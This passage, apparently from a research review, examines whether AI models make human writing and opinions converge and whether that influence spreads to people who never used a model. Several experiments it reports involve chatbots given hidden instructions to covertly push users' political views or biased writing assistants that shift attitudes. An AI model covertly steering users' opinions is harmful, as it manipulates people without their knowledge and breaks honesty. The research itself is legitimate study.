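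The code of people who had competed before ChatGPT also converged, so newcomers who rely on AI do not explain the result. But many of these veterans presumably now use assistants too, so their submissions don't show how they would write code alone.

### Convergence that began before ChatGPT

People whose first language is not English often leave traces of it in their English, even when they make no mistakes. If writing is becoming more alike, these traces should fade. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained two classifiers to predict authors' native language from the abstracts of scientific papers. They tested the classifiers on 1,200 papers about language technology, 50 from each of eight groups in each of three periods. The groups were American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so random guessing would be right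 12.5% of the time.

| Papers from | Correct, first classifier | Correct, second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 2016–2022 | 65.0% | 62.8% |
| 2023–2025 | 63.3% | 59.0% |

Most of the decline came before ChatGPT. Utami and Sasano link it to the much better machine translation that became available around 2016, though the papers' topics and authors also changed. The further decline after 2022 was not statistically significant for either classifier, but this is weak evidence that it was small. With 400 papers per period, the margin of error on the difference between two periods is about seven percentage points, so the later decline could have been as large as the earlier one.

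Japanese authors became much harder to identify, while Chinese authors remained about as easy as before. The group labels are estimates based on authors' names and where they worked.

Models can remove these traces. When Utami and Sasano had GPT-4o rewrite the oldest abstracts, the first classifier's accuracy dropped from 73% to about 48%. Its accuracy on real papers from 2023–2025 was much higher, probably because many authors use a model lightly or not at all.

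The Reddit data contain another convergence that cannot be attributed to ChatGPT. After correcting for length, Liu found that comments by conservatives and progressives in the same forum had moved much closer together in meaning. In the conservative forum, the squared distance between the two groups' average embeddings fell from 0.0145 in 2019 to 0.0018 in 2022, then stayed flat. Liu has no explanation for this, and part of it may reflect a change in who was posting. Someone who compared only 2019 with 2025 would have found a large convergence and might well have attributed it to ChatGPT.

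### Heavy use and consultation

Experiments can show whether using a model makes texts more alike, because the researchers know who used one. The results depend heavily on how people use the model. In their trial with essays on money and happiness, Abdulhai and colleagues divided the 55 people who could use a chatbot by how much they had relied on it, based on their own reports and their chat records. A group of 28 had generated less than 40% of their text with the chatbot, and many of them had asked it only for information or advice. The other 27 had relied on it heavily.

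In a plot of the embeddings, the heavy users' essays form a tight cluster away from everyone else's. Essays by people who only consulted the chatbot were spread out much like those by people who had no access to one. Plots of this kind can exaggerate clusters, but the essays' conclusions also differed. The share that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users than among people without a chatbot. The viewpoints heavy users expressed therefore converged, though the views they held may not have.

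The researchers assigned access at random, but people chose how heavily to use the chatbot. Those with little to say about money and happiness may have been the ones who let it do the writing. Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and had three models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students had made small revisions that changed the meaning in various directions. The models made larger changes that pushed the essays in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar.

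Editing a model's draft doesn't remove all of this sameness. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, each participant's revised drafts were closer in style to other participants' revised drafts than to what that participant had written alone.

Whether a model makes writing more alike also depends on its instructions. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had a model rewrite 1,375 student essays under three different prompts and had another model score the results. The rewritten essays varied 70% to 78% less in how well they held together, but more in how many perspectives they considered. Asking for stronger arguments and counterarguments also made the essays vary more in depth of reasoning. However, no students took part in the rewriting, and essays that vary in how many perspectives they consider may still come to the same conclusion.

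Light use may explain why one larger trial found no homogenization. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. They allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI, and about 70% of that group did. The share of text that a detector flagged as AI-generated was 22 percentage points higher in this group than in the control group, but its essays were no more alike. Students most often used AI to explain a concept, and only 29% of the group had it draft text. The students also wrote on six questions, so each group had only about 18 essays per question, and a small effect would have been hard to detect.

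### Has anyone's unaided writing converged?

The large collections of websites, conference papers, abstracts and contest programs cannot be used to answer this question, because they contain finished products and nobody knows how much a model contributed to most of them. The Reddit study comes a little closer because it followed individuals. Liu measured how similar each person's comments were to those of everyone else in their group that month. If people had been drifting towards a common way of writing, whether with a model's help or by picking up its style, this similarity should have increased after ChatGPT's release. It fell slightly in three of the four groups and did not change significantly in the fourth. However, this test adjusted for length less thoroughly than the main analysis, and the users' exposure to models is unknown.

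Only two of the experiments tested people after taking the model away. Contractor and Reyes brought their students back a week later to write another essay without AI. The groups no longer differed in how much of their text was flagged as AI, so the students did not seem to have absorbed the chatbot's style, though they had used it for only half an hour.

The other experiment, reported in *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), lasted longer. Over a week, 61 college students did creative tasks, and some of the students used ChatGPT for the first five days. The ChatGPT group's ideas became increasingly alike and remained more alike when the students had to work without it, but their creative performance returned to its starting level.

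Of these studies, only this one shows convergence among people working unaided. It was small and measured ideas in set tasks rather than ordinary writing. Its participants had used ChatGPT only days before, so the effect came from their own use. None of the studies shows that the writing of non-users has become more alike.

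## Does what people learn from a machine reach others who never met it?

To test second-hand influence directly, researchers have to control who is exposed to the machine and then measure people who were not. The studies of podcasts, websites and essays measured either users or people whose use is unknown. Experiments can avoid this problem because the researchers decide who learns from whom.

One long-established design is the transmission chain, in which one person does a task, a second learns from the first, a third learns from the second, and so on. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) traces the method to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who used it to study how memories change when people reproduce them repeatedly. If only the first person in the chain learned from a machine, any influence the machine has on the last person was passed on by people.

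### A strategy that outlived the machine

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment of this kind. The researchers paid 1,155 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to play an online game. Each player makes ten moves through a network of 12 points, and each link adds to or subtracts from the score. Players can see only the links leading out of their current point.

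The obvious strategy is to avoid losses. By going back and forth along links worth 200 points, a player can earn up to 10 × 200 = 2,000. The best strategy starts badly. Three losses of 50 points lead to a part of the network with links worth 400, so the highest possible score is

3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

People rarely explored this way. In their practice games, they chose a path with no losses 1,785 times, compared with 51 times among the same number of random paths. One player wrote, "Picking the negative point options makes no sense, after all."

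The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, all the players were human. In the other 15, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation, and people took all the other places. The machine was a small neural network that had learned the game by trial and error over 20,000 practice games, which took about five minutes. It was not a language model and could only play this game.

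From the second generation on, each player went through four steps:

1. Play two networks alone for practice.
2. See the average scores of five players drawn at random from the previous generation, and pick one to learn from. Players knew that some of the five might be machines, but not which.
3. On each of four networks, watch a replay of that player's moves, repeat them, and then try the same network alone.
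4. Play four new networks, which the next generation could watch in turn.

The networks in the last step were new, so players had to learn the strategy rather than memorise a sequence of moves. Only the second generation could watch a machine. The 360 people in the third, fourth and fifth generations of the populations with machines could learn only from other people, so they are the non-users in this experiment.

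Only one of the 600 players in the human-only populations found the best strategy unaided. That player was in the fourth generation, and four players in the fifth learned the strategy. In all 15 populations with machines, at least one person in the second generation learned it, and it survived to the fifth generation in nine of them.

"Survived" is a generous description, since a population qualified if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points. The average score of all the players gives a better idea of how much the machines changed:

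| Average points per network | Second generation | Fifth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Populations that began with machines | 1,887 | 1,815 |
| Human-only populations | 1,482 | 1,586 |
| Difference | 405 | 229 |

The difference in the fifth generation is statistically significant, though its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 72 to 407 points. Even in the populations that began with machines, the average score stayed below 2,000, so many players were not using the best strategy or were using it badly.

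The pass-through rate is the effect on people who had no contact with the machine divided by the effect on people who did. Here it is 229/405, or 57%, after three further steps from person to person. The strategy may have faded more slowly than that, because more than half of the drop from 405 to 229 came from improvement in the human-only populations, one of which had found the strategy by then.

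Many players understood what they had learned. After watching someone else play, 39.8% of players in the populations with machines wrote that players should accept losses on purpose, compared with 1.9% in the human-only populations. The idea spread only by example, because the next generation never saw these notes.

What players learned from the machines spread mainly because players chose their teachers by score. About 87% of players chose to learn from the highest scorer available. In the second generation that was usually a machine, and 90% of players picked a machine. By the fifth generation, every player's line of teachers led back to a machine. None of the 75 people who played alongside the machines in the first generation had a line of learners that lasted to the end.

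### Hard to discover, easy to learn, visibly better

Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery can change, in the long run, how people solve problems if it meets three conditions. People must be unlikely to find it themselves, since otherwise the machine adds nothing. They must also be able to learn it and pass it on, and to see that it works better than what they already do.

The researchers needed ten rounds of pilot studies to build a game that met all three requirements. In the first version, players could not repeat the best strategy even after someone had shown it to them. In the second, only 4 out of 10 could repeat it, even though they had written instructions as well. Players could repeat the strategy in a simpler version, but some now used it without having seen it. The researchers then hid the unexplored parts of the network, and later removed the networks in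 which accepting losses was not worthwhile. In the last pilot, 9 out of 20 players imitated the strategy without error.

The experiment shows that a machine's strategy can persist after the machine is gone. But the researchers adjusted the problem until the solution spread, so the result does not show how often this happens outside the laboratory. They expect it to happen only under a fairly narrow range of conditions.

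They also simulated 20 generations of 20 agents, each following either a good strategy or a mediocre one, with five machines added to the first generation. The good strategy tends to die out if it is hard to copy, especially when agents pay little attention to scores or when random noise hides the difference between good and mediocre players. But choosing a teacher carefully matters much less if machines are present in every generation, because later agents can learn the strategy from a machine again. Chatbots are closer to that case than to the experiment, in which the machines disappeared after one generation.

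Values don't fit the three conditions well. Suppose the transport planner's colleague comes away from ChatGPT believing that a city should put pedestrians' safety ahead of drivers' time. That view is easy to state and repeat, but many people held it long before chatbots existed, so finding it in the planner would be weak evidence that a model had influenced her. There is also no score for holding it, whereas in the game more points meant more pay and everyone could see who had earned the most. People can't settle a disagreement about pedestrians and drivers with such a score, partly because their values determine what they count as a good result.

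The game could therefore overstate how readily values spread, because the main reason the strategy spread would not apply to them. It could also understate how readily they spread, because people copy many things that bring no reward, as the players who picked up a chatbot's synonyms did, and may take values from people they admire or from what everyone around them seems to think. The game left out both of these influences, since players knew only the scores of the people they could choose from.

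*How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release for the study, mentions large language models alongside the finding and describes humans and machines as part of a single process of cultural evolution. That description may well be right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The machine had one goal, set by people, and a method that demonstrably beat theirs, whereas a language model gives advice on thousands of subjects, often with no agreed way to check whether it was good.

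Some transmission experiments use language models, but they keep the model in the chain. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), each participant in a five-by-five grid picked a neighbour's story and elaborated on it, over 25 rounds. In the mixed version, OpenAI's GPT-4o filled half of the places. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* divides the work on a text into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, and in one of its studies a person does one of these jobs while AI agents do the other three. These designs suit questions about working with AI, but because the model is present throughout, they cannot show what people keep and pass on after it is gone.

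*Lost Before Translation* (2026) tested how people respond to text that models have repeatedly rewritten. One model rewrote a text, another rewrote the result, and so on for 100 steps. Human participants then read either the original or the final version. They judged the final version more polished and more credible, although it conveyed the facts less well and offered fewer perspectives. This is relevant to non-users who read text that has passed through several models, but the experiment did not test whether readers would pass on the errors.

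### What chatbot users repeat to other people

In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) studied an earlier step, in which a user repeats a model's words to someone else. They recruited 97 people, mostly students, to answer five customer complaints with help from ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each participant a version of the chatbot with a hidden instruction to suggest either warm, empathic replies or formal ones that kept to company guidelines. Each participant then talked about the task for about five minutes with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used.

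The two versions exposed people to different words. "Sorry" appeared in 35 people's chats with the empathic chatbot and 3 people's chats with the formal one, while "regarding" appeared in 32 people's chats with the formal chatbot and 3 people's chats with the empathic one. In the interview, each utterance contained an average of 3.00 words that had also appeared in that participant's chat.

Most of that overlap needs no influence from the chatbot. Anyone who talks about customer complaints will say "customer" and "response". To find out how much overlap to expect anyway, Riedl and colleagues used a permutation test:

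1. Take everything a participant said in the interview.
2. Replace the words from their own chat with the words from the chat of someone picked at random from the other group.
3. Count the overlap again, for all the participants.
4. Repeat the swap 2,000 times.

If the chatbot's style had no effect on people's speech, the real chats should match their speech no better than the swapped ones. The average overlap with the swapped chats was 2.79 words, and fewer than 2% of the swaps produced an overlap as high as the real one (p = 0.0185). Excluding the utterances in which participants mentioned the AI barely changed the result.

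The effect is small. Riedl and colleagues describe it as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, but the difference between 3.00 and 2.79 is one extra word in about five utterances.

The difference may also partly come from the chatbot repeating the participant's own words. She helped write the real chat but not the swapped one, so the two differ in more than the chatbot's style. Suppose a participant who is fond of the word "resolve" types it in a prompt, ChatGPT repeats it in its draft, and she says it again in the interview. The word counts as overlap with her own chat but may be missing from a stranger's, so her own habit looks like the chatbot's influence. Participants wrote about one prompt per complaint, so this could have happened. Swapping chats between people who had used the same version of the chatbot would show how much of the difference this repetition explains.

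Riedl and colleagues use "spillover" in their paper's title to refer to words that a user carries from a chat into a later conversation. In research on experiments, the term usually means that treating some people affects others who were not treated. Only the interviewer could have picked up the words second-hand, and Riedl and colleagues did not analyse the interviewer's speech.

Their second experiment was closer to ordinary teamwork. Twenty teams, with 69 people in all, spent 40 minutes on a video call trying to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. A voice assistant played recorded messages at fixed times. The messages were either helpful or unhelpful, and the voice was either human or robotic. The researchers tracked what the teams called each object to see whether they switched to the assistant's words, for example from "diamonds" to "gems".

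They compared objects the assistant had just mentioned with objects it had not, to allow for changes that would have happened anyway. For the main objects in the puzzle, the share of mentions that used the assistant's term rose by about 6 percentage points. It rose by 15 points when the assistant was helpful and had a human voice, but did not rise when the assistant was unhelpful and had a robotic voice. A useful message therefore seems to make people more likely to adopt its wording.

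Every team member heard the assistant, so this experiment had no non-users either. Someone who started saying "gems" could have copied the assistant or a teammate. If only one member had heard the assistant, through headphones, any change in the others would have had to come through that person.

### A network in which everyone has a bot

For *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), Proma, Pate and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,265 people between October and December 2024. Participants saw a true or false statement on a political subject such as immigration or inflation, rated how far they believed it, read three responses to it, and could then change their rating. In the control group, all three responses came from other participants. In the treatment group, one came from a bot that argued for the correct answer and adapted its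 argument to the participant's likely news sources and style of reasoning. Participants then saw six responses and chose three of the accounts to follow. The whole procedure ran three times.

On a five-point scale, people who had read a bot's response moved 0.35 points towards the correct answer, compared with 0.10 in the control group. This is a direct effect of reading a model's output. The bot also seems to have led people to follow better-informed accounts, which is more relevant to second-hand influence. Proma and colleagues scored the followed accounts from 0 for the most accurate belief to 4 for the least accurate, and the average was 1.55 in the treatment group and 2.02 in the control group.

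But the two averages are not comparable. Before calculating them, the researchers removed the most accurate account that each participant followed, which was the bot for those who followed it and the best-informed human for those in the control group. Suppose someone in the control group follows three people who score 1, 2 and 3, where lower scores are more accurate. Removing the first leaves an average of 2.5. Someone in the treatment group follows the bot and two people who score 1 and 3, so removing the bot leaves an average of 2. The second person seems to have chosen more accurate people, although the humans they each followed were equally accurate on average.

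Only 70% followed the bot at least once, so this may not explain the whole gap, but it could easily explain a large part of it.

Every participant in the experiment's treatment group had their own bot, so the people they followed had also read a bot's output. To detect second-hand influence, the researchers would have had to place some participants without bots among people who had them, and see whether the beliefs of those without bots also became more accurate.

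### Doctors and their other patients

A hospital trial in China measured people with no access to the model. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered patients a medical chatbot before their appointments at a large public hospital in Sichuan in June 2025. They first randomly assigned 117 doctors to see some patients with access to the chatbot, and 62 doctors to see only patients without it. They then gave a link to the chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with the 117 doctors.

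| Group | Patient had access | Doctor saw patients with access |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Yes | Yes |
| Control | No | Yes |
| Unexposed | No | No |

Comparing the first two groups gives the effect of a patient's own access to the chatbot, and comparing the last two gives the spillover effect. Neither of the last two groups had the chatbot, so any difference between them would have to come from doctors who changed their habits after seeing patients who had it.

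The chatbot attached a caution to 70% of its mentions of general medication and about 90% of its mentions of antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine. It recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5% of its mentions of them. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' concern about legal liability.

The doctors' decisions changed in the same direction. Doctors prescribed medication in about 87% of all visits and ordered a diagnostic test in about 23%. A patient's access to the chatbot lowered the prescribing rate by 4.6 percentage points and raised the testing rate by 2.7. Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot. If access affected only those patients, using the chatbot lowered their prescribing rate by about 27 points and raised their testing rate by about 16.

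The chatbot never spoke to the doctors, but its advice to their patients changed what the doctors did, which is already a kind of second-hand influence. The effect was concentrated among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere. These doctors did not necessarily come to share the chatbot's caution about drugs. A doctor may order a test because the patient asks for one, without changing their own view of tests.

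In the spillover comparison, Chen and colleagues found no sign that the influence reached patients without access, who received much the same prescriptions and tests whether or not their doctor also saw patients with access. When the experiment ended, the differences between the two groups of doctors disappeared immediately.

The null result is unlikely to be due to doctors not knowing that their patients had used the chatbot. In the patient survey, 81% of respondents who had used it said they had told their doctor. The doctors seem to have noticed too. Those whose patients had access to the chatbot guessed that 25% of their patients had used AI, while the other doctors guessed 16%.

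A better explanation may be that the doctors met so few of these patients. Patients used the chatbot before 998 visits, or between eight and nine per doctor over the month. That was under 9% of visits booked online, and nearer 6% of all visits, because about a third were walk-ins, whose patients had no access to the chatbot. Doctors with years of training and settled habits would probably not rethink their prescribing after eight conversations. With only 179 doctors, the trial could also have missed a small effect.

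Contamination is also possible, because the doctors all worked at the same hospital. If those in the first group had told their colleagues about the chatbot's advice, both groups would have changed and the comparison would have shown no effect. Chen and colleagues think this unlikely, because doctors see patients in separate rooms and prescribing in the second group stayed stable.

The result is the best evidence so far that influence through a person can stop after one step. But it comes from a single month in which few patients used the chatbot, and it concerns professionals who heard advice from people with less expertise than they had. The planner's position is different because her colleague knows as much about roads as she does and may use ChatGPT every day.

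### One hub and many speakers

No experiment has yet followed a language model's influence through several people. The closest substitute is a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, in which a word spreads from one very well-connected speaker. Each of the 2,000 speakers has about six neighbours and prefers one of two synonyms. At the start, 10% prefer the word that the language model uses more often.

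The program picks a speaker at random. In 99.5% of cases, the speaker copies the current preference of a random neighbour. Otherwise, the speaker chooses afresh, with a 10% chance of taking the favoured word. After the network has settled, the researchers add a hub that represents the chatbot and always uses the favoured word. The hub becomes an extra neighbour of between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers. In other runs, an ordinary speaker with six neighbours has the same fixed preference.

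A rough calculation shows why a well-connected hub has such a large effect. Let *c* be the chance that the chosen speaker copies the hub. If 10% of speakers have the hub as one of seven neighbours, *c* is 0.10/7, or about 1.4%. Let *r* be the chance of a reset. When ordinary speakers copy each other, the average stays the same, so only the hub and the resets move it. In the long run, the share of speakers who use the favoured word settles near

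(*c* + 0.1 × *r*) / (*c* + *r*)

The formula ignores how neighbours cluster, so the simulation's figures will differ somewhat. The table gives the results for the reset rate Yakura and colleagues chose and for a rate ten times as high.

| Speakers linked to the hub | Long-run share using the word, 0.5% resets | Long-run share, 5% resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 21% | 11% |
| 2% | 43% | 15% |
| 5% | 63% | 21% |
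| 10% | 77% | 30% |

The reset stands for everything that pulls people back to their old way of speaking, such as older books or lifelong habits. The hub's influence depends heavily on how strong that pull is, which nobody has measured. If the pull is weak, even a hub that reaches one speaker in fifty has a large effect.

Other assumptions in the simulation also strengthen the hub's influence. Speakers copy it as readily as they copy a friend, and they never drop a word because it has come to sound like AI, as some people seem to have done with "delve". The hub's preference never changes, whereas the words that models favour change with each version. Its contacts are scattered at random through the population, while real chatbot users probably know many other users, which would slow the spread to everyone else. On the other hand, half of US adults now use chatbots, far more than the 10% in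 the simulation's most connected case.

If the simulation is even roughly right, comparing users with non-users is a poor way to look for influence. With 10% of speakers linked to the hub, the same calculation has about 80% of linked speakers and 76% of the others using the favoured word. A survey would show a difference of only about four points, although overall use of the word had risen from 10% to 77%.

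## Do opinions shaped by a model pass to other people?

An opinion can spread from a model through a user to a non-user only if the model shifts the user's opinion and the user then shifts the opinions of the people they talk to or write for. The pass-through rate measures the second step, but even a high rate matters little if the model barely shifts its users' opinions.

### How far a chatbot moves its own users

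Most experiments on persuasion by chatbots pay people to discuss a political subject with a chatbot that has instructions to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own subjects. They built a chatbot much like ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

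- In the covert group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's own position on universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening.
- In the control group, the chatbot had no such instruction.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, but then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their position.

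The table shows how far opinions moved towards the side the chatbot argued for, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for, or opposition to, $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

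The covert effect is only just distinguishable from zero, and the weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect at all.

One reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities to argue its position on basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and economic topic suggestions to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end. Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

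But the rarity of the argument in covert conversations explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only the people who heard the argument, it moved them by about 0.034/0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The argument was also much shorter in covert conversations, where the sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in open ones.

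The comparison is somewhat biased against the covert chatbot, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while many people in the covert group had heard their last argument days or weeks earlier. In a side experiment, participants paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it moved 0.17 standard deviations in favour of social media, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, 0.22 of its 0.36 would be left after three weeks, about three times the covert effect on people who heard the argument.

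Fading matters even more for second-hand influence, because users can pass on only what they still believe, or at least remember, when the subject next comes up.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into many everyday conversations, so they expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue. But they told the chatbot to be restrained, and a company willing to train a model to persuade could probably produce a larger effect. Everyone they surveyed had used the chatbot, so the results don't show whether users passed their opinions on to other people.

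A writing assistant can influence opinions on whatever subject the user is already writing about. In two experiments published in March 2026, over 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some had an assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences and always favored the same side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale. That is about as far as the open conversation moved people, although nobody had set out to debate. The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

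In the same experiments, writing with the assistant moved people's attitudes more than reading similar suggestions as fixed text, according to the abstract reposted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* A non-user who reads the finished essay is more like the people who only read the suggestions, so the writer may be more affected than the audience.

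*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Writers who work with an opinionated assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the assistant's. If the transport planner's colleague wrote his briefing note this way, he would have worked through the argument about wider roads in his own words, which might make him more willing to repeat it in a meeting.

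In an earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that argued for one side. The assistant's side affected both the writers' answers to a later survey and the opinions that 500 independent judges found in the posts. Other people could therefore encounter the model's opinion by reading the posts, but the judges were asked to assess them, so the experiment doesn't show whether reading them changed anyone's mind.

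A model may influence people even if they don't share its politics. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), partisan models shifted the opinions and decisions even of participants who supported the other party. In all these experiments, though, the researchers gave the model its slant. An ordinary chatbot with a milder slant would probably influence its users less.

### What readers take from model-written text

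People can read model-written text without ever using a chatbot. The readers in the following experiments were non-users in the looser sense. They used no model for the judgement under study, though many presumably use one at other times.

The largest test comes from Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. It had two main stages:

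1. A group of 1,501 adults in the United Kingdom each gave their views on three political proposals and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words on each. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version, working from the writer's rating of the proposal, bullet points or full paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion.
2. For each of five proposals, a separate group of 7,996 readers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, read one paragraph, and rated their agreement again.

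The writers left the model's version unchanged 77% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time, so many of them would presumably have published it. On a 100-point scale, the model-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than the human ones did. This effect is small, but it comes from reading only one paragraph on each proposal.

The extra persuasion came from the paragraphs in which the model had most changed the impression readers got of the writer, for example by making them seem more confident or better informed. The advantage was 2.87 points for those paragraphs and not significant where the model had changed little. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the changes probably made the text more persuasive. But they also found that models changed the impression most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the 2.87 points may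 partly reflect how unpersuasive those human paragraphs were. If so, a good human editor might have achieved much the same.

In the planner's case, the colleague got his argument about roads from ChatGPT, but these writers supplied the opinion and the model made it more persuasive. If people on both sides of an issue use models equally, their readers will move in opposite directions and average opinion may stay the same. Readers could still get a false idea of what other people think, because model-assisted writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident than they did in their own words.

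A model can also introduce the slant itself when it summarizes something. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or a model's summaries of those reviews. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. The abstract gives this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms.

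That figure does not describe the effect of a typical summary. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* explains that the researchers picked examples in which the model had changed the tone drastically, for instance from negative to positive. Across all the models and texts they tested, the summary changed the tone in about 26% of cases. Even if all those changes had been as drastic as the chosen ones and had pushed readers towards buying, and the other summaries had no effect, the average effect would be about 0.26 × 32, or 8 percentage points. The purchases were also imaginary, and some readers may have liked the summaries because they were shorter.

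Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether AI summaries of history affect people's opinions about how society should work. They gave 1,912 Americans accounts of two events, a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 for the teaching of minority history. Some participants read passages from Wikipedia. Others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote when asked for a plain, liberal or conservative account. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then rated their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

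| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, plain | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The model wasn't asked to take a side in the plain summary, but that summary still had half the effect of the deliberately liberal one. This result is the closest in this section to what happens when people read the AI summary above search results, as some people who don't use chatbots do.

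The result is also fragile. When Shu and colleagues divided the readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the plain summary had no significant effect in any group. Effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further test gave moderate support for no effect in each group. And because the experiment compares the summary with Wikipedia, it can show that the two accounts lead readers to different opinions, but not which account is more slanted.

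Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, says in *AI's hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) that the effects are modest but could compound for people who often ask chatbots about facts. The experiment did not test this possibility, because it measured opinions only once, just after reading. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign of accumulation over eight weeks, but their participants saw the chatbot's argument too rarely for this to be a strong test.

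### When the user talks to someone else

To test whether opinions shaped by a model pass from its users to other people, researchers must also measure the opinions of someone who heard about the subject only from a user. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) at first appears to do this. In the study, 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, first with a chatbot and then with another person. One version of the chatbot always opposed the student's view, another always supported it, and the third gave arguments on both sides.

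However, the other person was a research assistant following a script. The research assistant had to disagree with the student, using a fixed set of arguments, and then move gradually towards a consensus. Song and colleagues did not measure the research assistant's opinion, and doing so would have been meaningless because the research assistant was acting. The experiment therefore can't show whether the chatbot's influence went beyond the students.

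The study does suggest how chatbots might affect the way their users argue. After talking to the supportive chatbot, students expressed agreement with their partner in 49% of coded exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. If this is right, a flattering chatbot could lower the pass-through rate, because people who readily agree with a partner who contradicts them are less likely to change the partner's mind. But the statistical test treats the 502 exchanges as independent, although each student contributed about six, so it overstates the certainty of the difference.

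The result on the students' own opinions is weaker still. Of those who faced the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their stance, compared with 31% for the balanced chatbot and 33% for the supportive one. Moving from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change. In their discussion section, Song and colleagues describe this change as happening in the later conversation with a person, but they measured it by comparing answers from before and after the chatbot. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots is statistically significant by itself, but would not pass the stricter threshold they used when comparing how often the groups agreed.

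None of these experiments measured the opinions of people whose only contact with the chatbot was through one of its users. The hospital trial in Sichuan included patients without access to the chatbot, but it recorded their prescriptions and tests rather than their opinions. In the political experiment by Proma and colleagues, everyone in the treatment group had their own bot. Any estimate of the pass-through rate for opinions from a model is therefore a guess, and research on older ways of persuading people is the best basis for it.

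### Canvassers, television and retelling

David Nickerson measured a pass-through rate directly in *Is Voting Contagious?* (2008). Before elections in Denver and Minneapolis, canvassers visited homes with two registered voters and spoke to whichever one came to the door. They urged the person to vote in some homes, chosen at random, and talked about recycling in others.

To measure the direct effect, Nickerson compared people who answered the door and heard about voting with people who answered and heard about recycling. To measure the spillover effect, he made the same comparison between their housemates, who had not come to the door. He needed the recycling visits because people who answer the door may be more likely to vote than people who don't, so comparing the two members of a household would be misleading. He used public records of who voted, so he didn't have to rely on what people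 said.

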